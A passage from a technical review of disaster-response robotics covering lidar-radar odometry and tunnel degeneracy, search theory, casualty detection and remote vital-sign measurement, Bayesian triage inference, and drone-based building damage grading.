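4. Adjust the position. It moves and rotates the scan to minimise the sum of squared distances between the points and their surfaces.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the position stops changing, since a better position gives better matches.
6. Update. It combines the result with the prediction, corrects the estimated errors of the IMU and adds the scan to the map.

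The IMU can't do this alone, because a constant acceleration error of 0.01 m/s² shifts the position estimate by only 0.05 millimetres in the tenth of a second between scans, but by 18 metres after a minute. Lidar matching corrects this error at each scan, before it grows. If matching goes wrong, step 6 adds surfaces in the wrong places, and later scans then match against a faulty map.

### Degeneracy in a tunnel

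Matching a scan to the map can fail even in clear air. Degeneracy occurs when the scan can move in some direction without changing its fit to the map, so matching cannot determine the robot's position in that direction.

The mathematics follows from step 4. Let p be a point in the scan and n the unit normal of its matched surface, an arrow of length 1 at right angles to it. If the scan rotates by a small amount r and shifts by s, the distance from the point to the surface changes by (p × n)·r + n·s. Tuna, Nubert and colleagues (2024), in *Informed, Constrained, Aligned*, collect the six coefficients in a vector J = (p × n, n) and sum over all points to get the information matrix:

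A = Σ J Jᵀ.

Each eigenvector of A is a direction of motion, and its eigenvalue λ measures how quickly the fit worsens when the scan moves that way. If the distance measurements have independent errors with standard deviation σ, the error along that direction is σ/√λ. When λ is zero, the scan contains no information about motion in that direction.

Take a straight tunnel, with x along the axis, y across it and z upwards, and ignore rotation. Then A is just Σ n nᵀ. Suppose 600 points fall on the side walls, whose normals point along y, and 400 on the floor and roof, whose normals point along z:

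A = diag(0, 600, 400).

The scan can slide any distance along the tunnel and every point will still lie on the tunnel's surface. A lidar with ten times as many points would give diag(0, 6000, 4000), which still has no information about position along the axis.

Now suppose a collapse has blocked the tunnel, and 20 more points land on a rubble face at right angles to the axis. The matrix becomes diag(20, 600, 400). With σ = 2 centimetres, the error is 2/√20 = 0.45 centimetres along the tunnel and 2/√600 = 0.08 centimetres across it, so the error along the tunnel is about 5.5 times as large. These are best-case errors for one match, and in odometry they build up from scan to scan.

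Software can detect degeneracy by checking for small eigenvalues, but it needs a threshold for what counts as small. Hu and colleagues divide the largest eigenvalue by the smallest and raise an alarm when the ratio reaches 40. With equally weighted points, the blocked tunnel would have a ratio of 600/20 = 30 and raise no alarm, but it would raise one if 15 points fell on the rubble instead of 20. In their mine, a tunnel with plenty of features had ratios of up to 36.7, close to causing a false alarm. *SA-LIVO* (2026) criticises this dependence on hand-set thresholds.

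Noise can also hide the problem. Suppose measurement errors tilt all 1,000 wall, floor and roof normals by 10° along the tunnel's axis. Each normal then adds sin²10°, or about 0.03, to the x entry, for a total of about 30. This exceeds the contribution of 20 real points on the rubble, even though these surfaces still give no information along the axis.

A single ratio has other limits. *ALIVE-LIO* (2026) points out that it can't identify several undetermined directions at once, such as forwards and sideways on an open field. When the matrix includes rotation, its eigenvalues also depend on the choice of coordinates, because p × n changes when the origin moves. *Degenerate in Whose Frame?* (2026) examines this effect by changing only the coordinate frame for 365 pairs of scans from four public recordings.

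### Fusing all sensors at once

The simplest remedy for both smoke and degeneracy is to add sensors and combine all their estimates, weighting each by 1/σ², where σ is its expected error. This works as long as the expected errors are realistic. Suppose a robot has travelled 10 metres. Radar, with an expected error of 0.3 metres, gives the correct distance, but smoke has corrupted the lidar, which gives 5 metres. If the software still uses an expected lidar error of 0.1 metres, the weights are about 11 for radar and 100 for lidar, and the combined estimate is about 5.5 metres, close to the faulty lidar reading.

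A fixed combination of sensors can also be less accurate in clear air than a good sensor alone. *AF-RLIO* (2025) reports a test in which a wheeled robot drove through dense artificial smoke outdoors. FAST-LIO2, a widely used lidar-inertial method, failed as soon as the robot entered the smoke and had an error of 12.8 metres. A radar-inertial method and a fixed combination of radar and lidar had errors of 0.63 to 0.67 metres. Adjusting the combination to the conditions reduced the error to 0.55 metres, because radar errors then had less effect in the smoke-free parts.

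Mukherjee and colleagues tested a more selective form of fusion in a tunnel at Luleå University of Technology in Sweden. Their robot produced five position estimates, one from lidar and four from sets of one, two, four and six radars. The software ran five filters, each leaving out a different estimate, and compared them with a filter that used all five. It then combined only the filters whose difference from the full filter fell within limits it recalculated at every step.

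On a smoke-free path of 26 metres, the root-mean-square error (RMSE), which gives extra weight to large errors, was 2.17 for selective fusion and 2.99 for fusing everything. The paper doesn't state the unit, which is presumably metres. A single radar did better than either, at 0.97, while six radars together had an error of 3.98. Adding sensors didn't help when some of them contributed bad data. Another weakness of the selection method is that all four radar estimates use the same front radar, so one fault could affect them all.

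These numbers also depend on a doubtful reference, because the "true" path came from the lidar, which was one of the inputs. In two more runs, Mukherjee and colleagues filled the tunnel with light and dense smoke from a theatrical fog machine. They compared the paths with tape measurements but gave no error figures for these runs.

### Switching by a reliability score

A second group of methods uses one sensor at a time and switches when its data become unreliable. Mukherjee, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *When LiDAR Fades, Radar Takes Over*, used lidar-inertial odometry in clear air and radar-inertial odometry in smoke. Radar measures the speed at which each object approaches or recedes, known as the Doppler velocity, and several such speeds in different directions are enough to calculate the robot's own velocity without a map. But adding up velocities to estimate position causes drift,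 so a 1% error in speed becomes a one-metre error in position after 100 metres.

The reliability score came from a neural network trained to reconstruct normal sequences of lidar data. It used 12 features, including the number of points, their spread, the brightness of the reflections and the distance between the lidar and radar position estimates. If the reconstruction error exceeded the 99th percentile of its normal values, the software switched to radar. A separate rule forced a switch if the latest scan was more than 1.5 seconds old, because the network can't score missing scans.

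The team drove a ground robot along each of two routes in an underground tunnel twice, once in clear air and once in dense artificial smoke. In clear air, the software kept using lidar. On one of the smoky runs, it switched to radar after 78 seconds, 52 seconds before the lidar data went stale. The lidar-only position estimate ended up thousands of metres away, with an RMSE of about 18 kilometres relative to the estimate that switched to radar.

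There was no independent record of the robot's true position, so these figures only measure agreement between estimates. The switched estimate differed from the radar estimate by 1.11 metres RMSE. The two are identical by design after a switch to radar, so all of this difference arose while lidar was in use, which was about 28% of the run. During that part, the lidar and radar estimates must have been about 1.11/√0.28 = 2.1 metres apart, compared with 0.065 metres on the same route in clear air, so at least one of them had drifted before the switch.

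Late switching is the main danger. At five scans a second, the network's window of 100 scans covers 20 seconds, and the software also averages the latest 50 scores. This prevents needless switching but can dilute the signal of a sudden dust cloud. Without the features describing the number and spread of points, the software switched at 125 seconds, only five seconds before the data went stale. A network trained on one route in one tunnel may also misclassify an unfamiliar building as a sensor fault, causing an unnecessary switch to the less precise radar.

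### Constraining only the undetermined direction

In a tunnel, lidar still measures sideways and vertical movement very well, so switching it off wastes good information. If d is the undetermined direction, the software can take just that part of the motion from another source:

motion = (I − d dᵀ) × lidar motion + d dᵀ × motion from the other source,

where I is the identity matrix. In the straight tunnel, this means using lidar for y and z and, for example, a count of wheel turns for x.

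This depends on finding d correctly. *LiLi* (Hulchuk, Bayer and Faigl, 2026) replaces the eigenvalue check with a direct test, which shifts and rotates the matched scan slightly and then matches it again. The scan returns to its original place unless the surroundings leave some motion undetermined, in which case it settles somewhere else and the difference reveals that motion. The test is less sensitive to noise because the second match pairs points with surfaces again. It can also find combined motions, such as moving forward while turning in a curved tunnel.

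They tested both methods on a wheeled robot in a curved tunnel 260 metres long, with a surveying instrument recording its true position. Ordinary lidar-inertial odometry failed as soon as the robot entered. On a single pass, the eigenvalue method had an error of 0.37 metres and the new one 0.29 metres. On a 430-metre round trip, the eigenvalue method failed because it didn't detect the degeneracy at the cluttered entrance. This corrupted the map, which prevented the method from detecting degeneracy later. The new method completed the trip with an error of 0.54 metres. However, it may report degeneracy wrongly in highly repetitive places.

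Wheel rotation cannot always replace the missing lidar information, because wheels can slip on rubble and drones have no wheels. *DGV-DLIVO* (Zhang, 2026) used a camera instead. The software looked for parts of the image, such as stains and joints in the wall, where brightness changed along the direction in which lidar could not determine position. It then used lidar to find their distance. The camera affected the position estimate only in that direction, and the software removed the lidar's unreliable information there.

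Zhang pushed the sensors on a cart through 40 metres of a hydropower tunnel with markers every 2 metres. Zhang's method had a root-mean-square error of 2.00 metres along the tunnel, compared with 5.67 to 26.62 metres for five other methods. Two lidar-inertial methods detected almost no forward movement. Zhang's method overestimated the final distance as 43.46 metres. It also needs visible detail. Images from a dark, round pipe had too little contrast to use, and smoke would cause the same problem.

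If no other source is available, the software can hold the undetermined direction at its predicted value. Tuna and colleagues found it necessary to intervene in the matching itself when a robot had no reliable outside estimate. This protects the map but doesn't supply the missing information. *Degeneracy-Orthogonal Geometric Constraints for LiDAR SLAM* (2026) notes that odometry alone can't reliably correct drift that has already built up. To correct that drift, the robot needs a landmark or a place it can recognise.

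### Smoke and bare walls in one coal mine

Hu and colleagues tested a system that deals with smoke and degeneracy separately. It normally combines lidar, an IMU and a camera. When the estimated share of light passing through the air falls to 0.4, it reduces the camera's influence and adds radar velocities. When the eigenvalue ratio reaches 40, it adds wheel measurements.

The wheeled robot drove through about 280 metres of connected coal-mine tunnels at 0.3 metres a second. The first tunnel was smoky but had plenty of features, and the last was free of smoke but bare and repetitive. A surveying instrument provided 20 reference positions.

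| Version or method | Average error |
|---|---|
| Full system | 5.68 m |
| Without wheels | 15.42 m |
| Without radar | Failed in the smoke |
| Without radar or wheels | 23.96 m |
| GaRLIO (radar, lidar, IMU) | 17.21 m |
| R3LIVE (lidar, IMU, camera) | 31.60 m |
| 4DRadarSLAM (radar) | 45.45 m |
| FAST-LIVO2 (lidar, IMU, camera) | Failed in the smoke |

Radar helped GaRLIO and the version without wheel odometry get through the smoke, but both drifted in the bare tunnel. The version with wheel odometry but no radar did worse than the one with neither, because it didn't finish. The full system performed best by a wide margin, but its average error would still have exceeded the 5-metre limit for scoring a find in the Subterranean Challenge. It also depended on the wheels gripping the ground.

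The 2026 experiments took place in real tunnels, but each tested its method at only one site. Their errors aren't directly comparable because the experiments used different routes and references.

| Experiment | Conditions | Result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mukherjee and colleagues, selective fusion | 26 m, no smoke | RMSE 2.17 | All sensors 2.99; one radar 0.97 |
| Mukherjee and colleagues, switching | Dense artificial smoke | 1.11 m from the radar estimate | No true position available |
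| Hulchuk and colleagues | 430 m, curved tunnel | 0.54 m | Eigenvalue method failed |
| Zhang | 40 m, bare tunnel | RMSE 2.00 m | 5.67 to 26.62 m |
| Hu and colleagues | About 280 m, smoke and bare walls | Average 5.68 m | 17.21 to 45.45 m, or failed |

### Rebuilding a clear colour image

Most pretrained detection models accept only ordinary colour images, so they cannot directly use data from other sensors, even when those sensors still work. Ke, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked in *SenseWeather* whether an image generator could use depth and infrared data to rebuild a clear colour image from a degraded one. Existing detectors could then use the rebuilt image without retraining.

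The team ran the whole test in the AirSim simulator, where they could record the same view with and without severe rain, snow, dust, fog or darkness. They trained two generators, Qwen-Image-Edit and RealFill, on about 10,000 examples from one simulated dock. The 625 test images came from four other environments and from new viewpoints at that dock. The scores below are average precision, in per cent, which combines precision and recall at different confidence levels. A detection counts if its box and the true box have an intersection over union (IoU) of at least 0.5.

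| Detector | Degraded image | Qwen, colour only | Qwen, all sensors | RealFill, all sensors | Original clear image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding DINO | 30.9 | 35.7 | 41.1 | 30.5 | 42.1 |
| Florence-2 | 15.0 | 18.3 | 20.8 | 10.0 | 24.2 |
| Falcon | 3.4 | 4.0 | 5.6 | 6.1 | 4.0 |
| OmDet-Turbo | 9.8 | 12.6 | 13.1 | 10.5 | 14.1 |
| YOLO-World | 5.7 | 6.6 | 7.3 | 4.8 | 7.5 |

Adding depth and infrared data improved detection on the images rebuilt by both generators, whichever detector was used. Detectors also did better on Qwen's rebuilt images than on the degraded ones in every case. With RealFill, three of the five detectors did better on the degraded image than on the rebuilt one, even when the generator used all the sensors. Anyone considering this approach should therefore compare it with running the detector directly on the degraded image, as well as with a generator that uses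 colour alone.

Averaged over both generators and two kinds of task, the extra sensors added 7.1 percentage points in fog, 6.4 in dust and 4.3 in darkness, but only 0.9 in rain and nothing in snow. An image's similarity to the clear original did not reliably predict its usefulness. On a separate set of images, Qwen's output with all sensors was less similar to the original, pixel by pixel, than its colour-only output.

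The results may not carry over to a search for survivors, because the scenes showed containers, cranes and vehicles at docks, an island base and a refinery. Real fog and dust can also impair the depth sensor meant to help. More seriously, a generator fills gaps with what its training makes plausible, so it could replace a partly hidden person with rubble or add a person who isn't there. Responders would need to check any person found in a generated image against the original thermal, lidar or radar data.

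## Finding people and judging their injuries

Good sensors and reliable positioning are of little use if a robot searches the wrong place. Search planners repeatedly choose an area, search it, check anything that might be a person, and revise their estimate of where the missing people are. The mathematics behind this, search theory, dates from the hunt for submarines in the Second World War. Once a robot has found someone, it can look for signs of how serious their injuries are.

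### Where to look first

The U.S. Coast Guard's *The Theory of Search* (1996) gives the basic rule:

chance of success = chance that the person is in the area × chance of detecting them if they are.

Suppose there is a 50% chance that someone is under a collapsed school, but a drone's camera would detect only 20% of the people there, so the drone has a 10% chance of finding someone. A nearby park has only a 20% chance of containing a casualty, but the drone would detect 90% of people in the open, so its chance of finding someone there is 18%. The drone should search the park first, while the school needs dogs or a sensor that can find people under rubble.

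The chance of detection depends on the sensor, the surroundings and how much the team searches. Planners summarise the first two in a number called the sweep width. *Compatibility of Land SAR Procedures with Search Theory*, a review for the US National Search and Rescue Committee, explains how to measure it by moving the sensor over evenly scattered targets, counting the detections per hour, and dividing by the density of targets and the sensor's speed. If a drone with sweep width W flies a distance L over an area A, and its path is effectively random relative to the person, the chance of detection is 1 − e^(−WL/A). With a sweep width of 30 metres, flying 20 kilometres over one square kilometre gives a 45% chance. Doubling the distance raises it to 70%. If trees halve the sweep width, the original flight gives 26%.

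*Beyond Platform Type* (Nilsen, Størdal and colleagues, 2026) used a field trial in Norway to measure the chance of detecting a person from the air. Six helicopter crews and six drone teams flew 48 sorties to search for volunteers who stayed still, and on average found more than 83% of them. In dense spruce forest, the figure was 73.3% for drones and 71.4% for helicopters. Finding people in a disaster would be harder, because these volunteers wore coloured hats and shirts, cool air made them stand out in thermal images, and none of them was under rubble. The results also mostly reflect human skill, since only one drone team used AI software and the researchers did not analyse that team's results separately.

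### From a drone image to a casualty's position

DARPA's Triage Challenge has produced several systems in which drones find people and ground robots examine them. Hughes, Hussing and colleagues (2025), in *A Multi-Robot Platform for Robotic Triage Combining Onboard Sensing and Foundation Models*, describe the University of Pennsylvania's version:

1. Detect. Two versions of YOLOv8, a fast object-detection network, find people in the drone's images, one in colour by day and the other in thermal images at night.
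2. Locate. The software projects a line from the camera through the centre of each detection and calculates where it meets the ground.
3. Merge. A detection within 2 metres of a known casualty updates that casualty's position. Any other detection becomes a new casualty.
4. Match. A ground robot finds the person with its own camera and measures their position with lidar. If this is within 2 metres of the drone's estimate, the robot keeps the same identity number.

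The second step assumes the ground is flat, so it can misplace people on rubble. If someone is on top of a 5-metre pile and the drone sees them at 30° from the vertical, their estimated position will be off by 5 × tan 30°, or 2.9 metres. The system could then count one person as two when the drone passes on the other side. The 2-metre rule can also merge two people lying side by side into one casualty.

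### Why detectors miss buried and injured people

Most detectors learn from photographs in which someone has drawn a box around each person. The network learns patterns that help it find the boxes, such as a head above shoulders or a pair of legs, and scores how likely each candidate is to be a person. Rubble can hide most of these body parts, and an injured person may lie in a position that was rare in the training images. If the people who drew the boxes skipped partly hidden bodies, the network may have learned to treat a lone arm as background.

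Visible body parts can also be tiny in an image. If each pixel covers 2 centimetres of ground, an adult lying in the open is about 85 pixels long, but an exposed forearm is about 4 pixels wide.

Josh Gaus, an engineer on the University of Maryland's RoboScout team, warns in the university's *Robot-Assisted Triage* that robots will miss casualties who are half-buried, behind foliage or missing a limb if the training data had no such cases. Popular datasets have few such cases. Manzini and Murphy (2023), in *Open Problems in Computer Vision for Wilderness SAR*, examined three datasets for wilderness searches and found that the people in them often wore clean, bright clothes and stood in the open, and some were holding drone controllers. Real missing people are often muddy and tend to seek shelter. *UAV-Enhanced Combination to Application* (2024) introduced C2A, a dataset that focuses on partly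 hidden people in disaster scenes, whom earlier datasets had neglected.

An average score can hide how poorly a detector finds people who are partly buried. Suppose a detector finds 95% of fully visible people and 30% of half-buried ones. Its recall would be 92% on a test set where only 5% of people are half-buried, but 63% at a collapsed building where half of them are. Developers should therefore report recall separately for different degrees of visibility.

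### Rare targets and false alarms

Detection software often cuts large images into tiles and checks each one. Let r be the recall, f the false-positive rate (the share of empty tiles that trigger an alarm) and p the share of tiles that contain a person. Then

precision = r × p / [r × p + f × (1 − p)].

A detector with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate sounds accurate, but its precision depends heavily on how rare people are:

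| Tiles containing a person | Tiles searched | People found | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1,000 | 90 of 100 | 9 | 91% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 90 of 100 | 9,999 | 0.9% |

The detector is equally good in both rows, but the second has far more empty tiles that can cause false alarms. To reach even 50% precision there, the detector could raise only one false alarm per 11,000 empty tiles. A test set in which most images show a person therefore gives a misleading idea of how many false alarms to expect in the field.

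Even with low precision, the detector is useful because it would reduce the number of tiles a reviewer has to check from a million to about 10,000. Sending a rescue team to each of those tiles would still be impossible, so the system needs a second check.

### Confirming a find

Suppose a thermal image of each flagged tile lets reviewers keep 95% of the real people and only 5% of the false alarms. This leaves about 86 people and 500 false alarms, which raises precision from 0.9% to 15%. Reviewers would also miss four or five people the first detector had found, so a tile that fails the thermal check may still contain a person.

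The calculation assumes that errors in the two checks are independent, but a sun-warmed rock about the size of a person could cause errors in both. On the sunny third day of the Norwegian trial, warm rocks made volunteers harder to pick out in thermal images.

Rescuers can use radar to look for breathing where debris blocks a camera's view. *Non-Contact Vital Signs Detection with UAV-Borne Radars* (Rong, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2020) describes drone radars that measure breathing and heart rate through clothing and building materials. *Emergency Response Person Localization and Vital Sign Estimation* (2023) reports an experiment with a radar on a ground robot, in which a wall of hollow cinder blocks 17 centimetres thick completely blocked the radar's line of sight to the volunteers. Such a wall is much easier for radar to penetrate than several collapsed floors of reinforced concrete, because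 steel reflects radar waves.

### When to look again

An unsuccessful search is also evidence. If p is the chance that the person was in an area and d is the chance that the search would have detected them there, Bayes' rule gives the new probability:

p × (1 − d) / [p × (1 − d) + (1 − p)].

If an area has a 70% chance of containing the person, and a search with a 60% chance of detecting them there finds nothing, the chance that they are in that area falls to 0.7 × 0.4 / (0.28 + 0.30) = 0.28/0.58, or about 48%. The calculation in the Coast Guard guide stops at 28%, which is enough for ranking areas. Dividing by 58% makes the probabilities add up to 100% again.

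After every search, planners can update the map of where the missing people or wreckage might be. *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447* (2014) describes how analysts updated such a map for four unsuccessful searches in turn, starting each update from the previous one. French investigators used the final map to plan the search that found the aircraft in 2011.

The update is only as accurate as the estimate of d. The table compares what planners would believe if they assumed a 60% chance of detection with what they should believe if the true chance was 30%.

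| Unsuccessful searches | Probability if detection is 60% | Probability if detection is 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 70% |
| 1 | 48% | 62% |
| 2 | 27% | 53% |

After one search, the planners would think the person was more likely to be elsewhere and might move on, although there is still a 62% chance that the person is in the first area. A detector's recall on clean test images is an especially risky estimate of d. If that recall were 90%, using it would lower the planners' estimate to 19% after one search.

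Repeating a search can add less to the chance of finding someone than expected. The Coast Guard guide calculates that searches with detection chances of 60% and 70% have a combined chance of 1 − 0.4 × 0.3, or 88%, but this assumes that they fail independently. Suppose there is a 40% chance that a missing person is under a slab, where a drone's camera can't detect them, and the camera detects anyone who isn't. The first flight has a 60% chance of detecting the person, and the chance stays at 60% however many times the drone repeats the same flight. A different sensor or viewing angle would help more.

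*The true detection probability versus the subjective detection probability* (2026) shows that a search plan that is optimal under the planner's beliefs may not have the highest true chance of detection. That chance approaches 100% as search time increases without limit, but casualties can't wait that long. If searchers still haven't found someone when the estimated chance of having done so is very high, the Coast Guard guide advises planners to reconsider whether they're looking in the right place.

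Having robots search more may also be a mistake when they could be leading people out. *PA-SaR* (Dimša, Grouev and colleagues, 2026) reports simulations in which more exploration did not necessarily lead to more rescues.

### Two mountain searches

Patricia Wu-Murad, a 60-year-old hiker, disappeared in the mountains of Nara, Japan, on 10 April 2023. After the official search ended, private teams spent about three weeks collecting drone imagery. According to *Improving Drone Imagery For Computer Vision/Machine Learning in Wilderness Search and Rescue* (2023), neither commercial image-search software nor people inspecting the images found any sign of her, and the family asked CRASAR for help.

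Manzini and Murphy analysed 18,759 photographs and video frames for a private search for a missing person. They first used software that flags unusual colours. It selected 5,234 images, but the team checked them all by eye and found nothing to pass to the searchers. They then used two versions of a person detector, which had a precision of 83% and a recall of 91% on its test dataset. The final version flagged 1,377 images, and the team sent the searchers only four images from the two versions combined. The search ended on 30 May without finding her.

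The detector often mistook rocks, bushes and branches for people, and it missed members of the search team who were in plain view. Nobody knows whether it also missed Wu-Murad, because she may not have been in any of the images. Dense trees covered much of the area.

A search on Monviso, a mountain in the Italian Alps, had a clearer result. Nicola Ivaldo, a 64-year-old climber, had been missing since September 2024. NDTV's *Hiker Missing For Nearly A Year Found After AI Spots His Helmet* reports that Italy's mountain rescue corps turned to AI after conventional methods failed. ExplorersWeb's *AI Solves the Mystery of Missing Italian Climber* reports that drones took 2,600 images of 183 hectares in five hours in July 2025. Software analysed them in an afternoon and flagged a cluster of red pixels, which turned out to be the helmet on Ivaldo's body. Advnture's *The future of mountain rescue*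 reports that bad weather delayed the recovery by a few days.

The software on Monviso detected an unusual colour rather than a human shape, much like the first method in the Wu-Murad search. Conditions were better on Monviso because clues from Ivaldo's phone had narrowed the search to the north face, and a red helmet stands out on bare rock and ice. Searchers recovered a body after ten months, so the case shows that AI can speed up image review, but not that it can find a survivor in time.

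### Measuring breathing and heartbeat from a distance

Once a robot reaches a casualty, it can try to measure vital signs without touching the person. The University of Maryland's *About RoboScout* describes how a robot first comes within 2 to 5 metres to assess the airway, then within 1 to 2 metres to assess breathing and circulation.

Rampure, Sakib and colleagues (2026), in *Contactless Respiratory Monitoring on Heterogeneous Mobile Robots*, measured breathing with cameras on two four-legged robots and a wheeled one. Their software works as follows:

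1. It chooses a camera according to the brightness of the scene.
2. A neural network finds the shoulders and hips, which define the chest area.
3. The robot stands still and records the chest for 70 seconds.
4. The software tracks the brightness of 64 patches of the chest and keeps only changes that repeat 8 to 35 times a minute.
5. It scores how regular the signal is in each 15-second window, discards poor windows and combines the rest into a breathing rate.

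Colour cameras worked at up to 8 metres, a near-infrared camera with its own lamps at up to 6, and a low-resolution thermal camera only at 2. A low-light camera worked at up to 8 metres in complete darkness. Beyond 6 metres, however, the method failed for people lying down, as many casualties will be. A camera about 60 centimetres above the ground views a lying body end-on or at a shallow angle, so the network can't locate the shoulders and hips.

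Rampure and colleagues told the volunteers to breathe normally, hold their breath and then breathe deeply, and checked that the measurements were plausible. They did not compare the results with a sensor worn by the volunteers. The software consistently rejected the breath-holding period as a poor signal. This avoids reporting a false breathing rate, but a casualty who has stopped breathing would produce the same result as a bad camera view. The frequency limits also exclude very slow and very fast breathing, either of which can be a sign of serious trouble.

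Robot vibration is a further problem, which the team left for future work. If breathing moves the chest by 5 millimetres, the shift viewed from a camera 8 metres away is 0.005/8 radians, or 0.036°. A robot that sways by the same angle shifts the image just as much. Vibration also affects radar, because a movement x changes the phase of the returning wave by 4πx/λ, where λ is the wavelength. At a wavelength of 5 millimetres, a chest movement of 0.3 millimetres from a heartbeat changes the phase by about 43°, and so does a 0.3-millimetre movement of the robot. Filtering removes vibration only if the vibration and the vital sign have different frequencies.

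Hughes and colleagues tested several methods on volunteers who moved, covered their chests with their arms or lay at different angles. Chest belts measured the true rates.

| Method | Vital sign | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Skin colour in video | Heart rate | Needs a clear view of skin and often took about 45 seconds to process |
| MTTS-CAN, a neural network for video | Both | Tended to give a normal rate whatever the true one was |
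| Millimetre-wave radar | Both | Body movement can drown out the signal |
| Pulsed radar | Breathing | Needs a view of the front of the chest |
| Thermal camera aimed at the nostrils | Breathing | Needs a clear view of the face and air well below or above body temperature |
| Event camera, which records changes in brightness | Breathing | Often fails after even a slight twitch |

The thermal method agreed with the chest belt about 90% of the time when breath and skin differed from the air temperature by at least 3°C. For heart rate, the team eventually chose millimetre-wave radar and used a loudspeaker to ask casualties to keep still, though someone who is confused or in severe pain may not comply.

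MTTS-CAN looked accurate at first, and the team used it in the contest's first year. Later analysis suggested that it tended to report 72 to 78 beats per minute regardless of the true heart rate, which is close for most healthy volunteers. Suppose nine people have heart rates between 65 and 85, and a tenth, who is losing blood, has a rate of 130. A constant reading of 75 would be within 10 beats for the first nine but 55 too low for the person who most needs help. Tests of vital-sign software therefore need to include people with abnormal rates.

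### Bleeding, wounds and alertness

Hughes and colleagues compared three ways to assess visible injuries. The first used a vision-language model to answer short yes-or-no questions. The second trained simple classifiers on features from DINOv3, a general-purpose image encoder. The third used Grounding DINO, which finds objects from a text description, to locate wounds and match them to parts of the body.

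| Sign | Vision-language model | DINOv3 classifier | Grounding DINO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe bleeding | 47.8 | 50.5 | 43.9 |
| Eyes open or closed | 80.6 | 56.9 | 56.8 |
| Head injury | 79.1 | 69.1 | 83.5 |
| Torso injury | 74.6 | 52.1 | 62.6 |
| Leg injury | 64.2 | 35.6 | 48.2 |
| Arm injury | 68.7 | 55.3 | 54.0 |

The best result for severe bleeding, the most urgent sign in the table, was no better than tossing a coin. Clothing can hide or absorb blood, and a dark stain may be water or mud. As with damage grades, accuracy can look high because most casualties don't have the injury being assessed. Much of the team's training data came from mannequins and actors with make-up wounds, so performance on real injuries could differ.

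The system runs the model on two views of each casualty and reports an injury if either output is "yes". This helps when a wound is visible from only one side, but it increases false alarms. If each view had an independent 20% chance of a false "yes", the chance of a false alarm would be 36%.

The robot assesses alertness by playing instructions and recording the casualty's reply. Speech-recognition software transcribes the reply, and the vision-language model judges whether it makes sense. Other software tracks the casualty's joints across three images to detect movement. A casualty who doesn't reply may be unconscious, deaf or unable to hear the robot over the noise.

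### Inferring signs that the robot could not observe

Carnegie Mellon University's team added a Bayesian network, a model of how likely each sign is given the others. Rusiecki, Morales and colleagues had no suitable data to learn the probabilities from, so they based them on interviews with three emergency-medicine experts (*A Bayesian Reasoning Framework for Robotic Systems in Autonomous Casualty Triage*, 2026). For example, they set the chance that someone with a head wound has closed eyes at 70%.

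Suppose a robot sees closed eyes but can't see the rest of the head. If 25% of casualties have head wounds, and 20% of those without one have closed eyes, the chance of a head wound is

0.25 × 0.7 / (0.25 × 0.7 + 0.75 × 0.2) = 54%.

The team tested the network on 20 simulated casualties in two contest runs. The robots failed to find one of them, so the network could assess at most 19.

| Sign | Detectors alone: correct / attempted | With the network: correct / attempted |
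|---|---|---|
| Severe bleeding | 6 / 12 | 12 / 19 |
| Breathing difficulty | 5 / 6 | 16 / 19 |
| Head injury | 0 / 0 | 15 / 19 |
| Torso injury | 0 / 0 | 11 / 19 |
| Leg injury | 8 / 14 | 11 / 19 |
| Arm injury | 3 / 14 | 8 / 19 |
| Eyes | 0 / 1 | 8 / 19 |
| Movement | 0 / 0 | 8 / 19 |
| Speech | 3 / 8 | 7 / 19 |
| Total | 25 / 55 | 96 / 171 |

Correct answers rose from 14% to 53% of the 180 possible. Most of the gain came from answering more often, since accuracy among attempted answers rose only from 46% to 56%. The detectors gave no reading for head injuries, so all 15 correct answers about them came from the experts' general rules and the other signs. Rusiecki and colleagues compared the network with random guessing. Always giving the most common answer for each sign would have been a tougher comparison, especially if most casualties had no head injury.

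The network can also spread a detector's error because it treats each detector's answer as certain. If a detector mistakes a folded leg for an amputation, the network will probably infer severe bleeding as well. The team did not observe this in its tests but recommends checking for it. A medic needs to know which signs the robot observed and which the network inferred, because a closer look could still change the inferences.

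## Assessing building damage from drone images

After a hurricane or tornado, emergency managers need to know which buildings the storm damaged and how badly before they decide where to send crews and supplies. Drones can photograph a neighbourhood within hours, but at recent disasters they have produced 47 to 369 gigabytes of images a day, more than the experts on the scene can inspect.

CLARKE (Computer vision and Learning for Analysis of Roads and Key Edifices), a Texas A&M University system, does the first round of damage grading. Florida used it after Hurricanes Debby and Helene in 2024. Its developers know of no earlier AI system that graded buildings from drone images during a real disaster response, although others had done so from satellite images. They also recorded what went wrong, so readers can trace CLARKE's images from the drone flight to the emergency manager.

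### From photographs to a list of buildings

Manzini, Perali and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges and Research Directions*, describe how the system worked at the two hurricanes:

1. A drone flies over the area and photographs it from above.
2. Mapping software stitches the photographs into an orthomosaic, a single map in which every pixel has a latitude and longitude.
3. The field team sends the images to the researchers who run the model.
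4. Software lays building outlines over the orthomosaic. Microsoft had already extracted these outlines from satellite images.
5. A neural network gives each pixel a damage grade.
6. The software adds up the pixel grades inside each outline to choose one grade for the whole building.
7. A researcher checks the results and sends them to emergency managers.

The grades come from the Joint Damage Scale, which researchers first developed for satellite images. The four grades are no damage, minor damage, major damage and destroyed. A fifth label, "un-classified", is for buildings that are no longer there but probably weren't destroyed by the disaster.

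The file format affected who could use the results. During Debby, the researchers mainly sent maps and data files that need specialist software. The drone team had access to only one mapping specialist, at an emergency operations centre, who soon had too much work. For Helene, the researchers added spreadsheets and PDFs with street addresses, which anyone could open.

### Training on ten disasters

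*CRASAR-U-DROIDs* (Manzini, Perali et al., 2024) describes the 21,716 labelled buildings behind CLARKE. They come from 52 orthomosaics of six hurricanes, a tornado outbreak, a wildfire, a volcanic eruption and the collapse of an apartment block. Emergency officials ordered the flights during the responses to these disasters, so the images resemble what the system receives in use.

| Grade | Buildings | Share |
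|---|---|---|
| No damage | 11,269 | 52% |
| Minor damage | 6,092 | 28% |
| Major damage | 2,346 | 11% |
| Destroyed | 1,384 | 6% |
| Un-classified | 625 | 3% |

Fifty-five of the project's 130 annotators graded the buildings. Reviewers then corrected or sent back 10.4% of the image tiles, and a committee changed the labels of 5.9% of the buildings. The labels describe only what someone can see from above, which may differ from what an inspector would find inside. People also often grade the same building differently in drone and satellite images.

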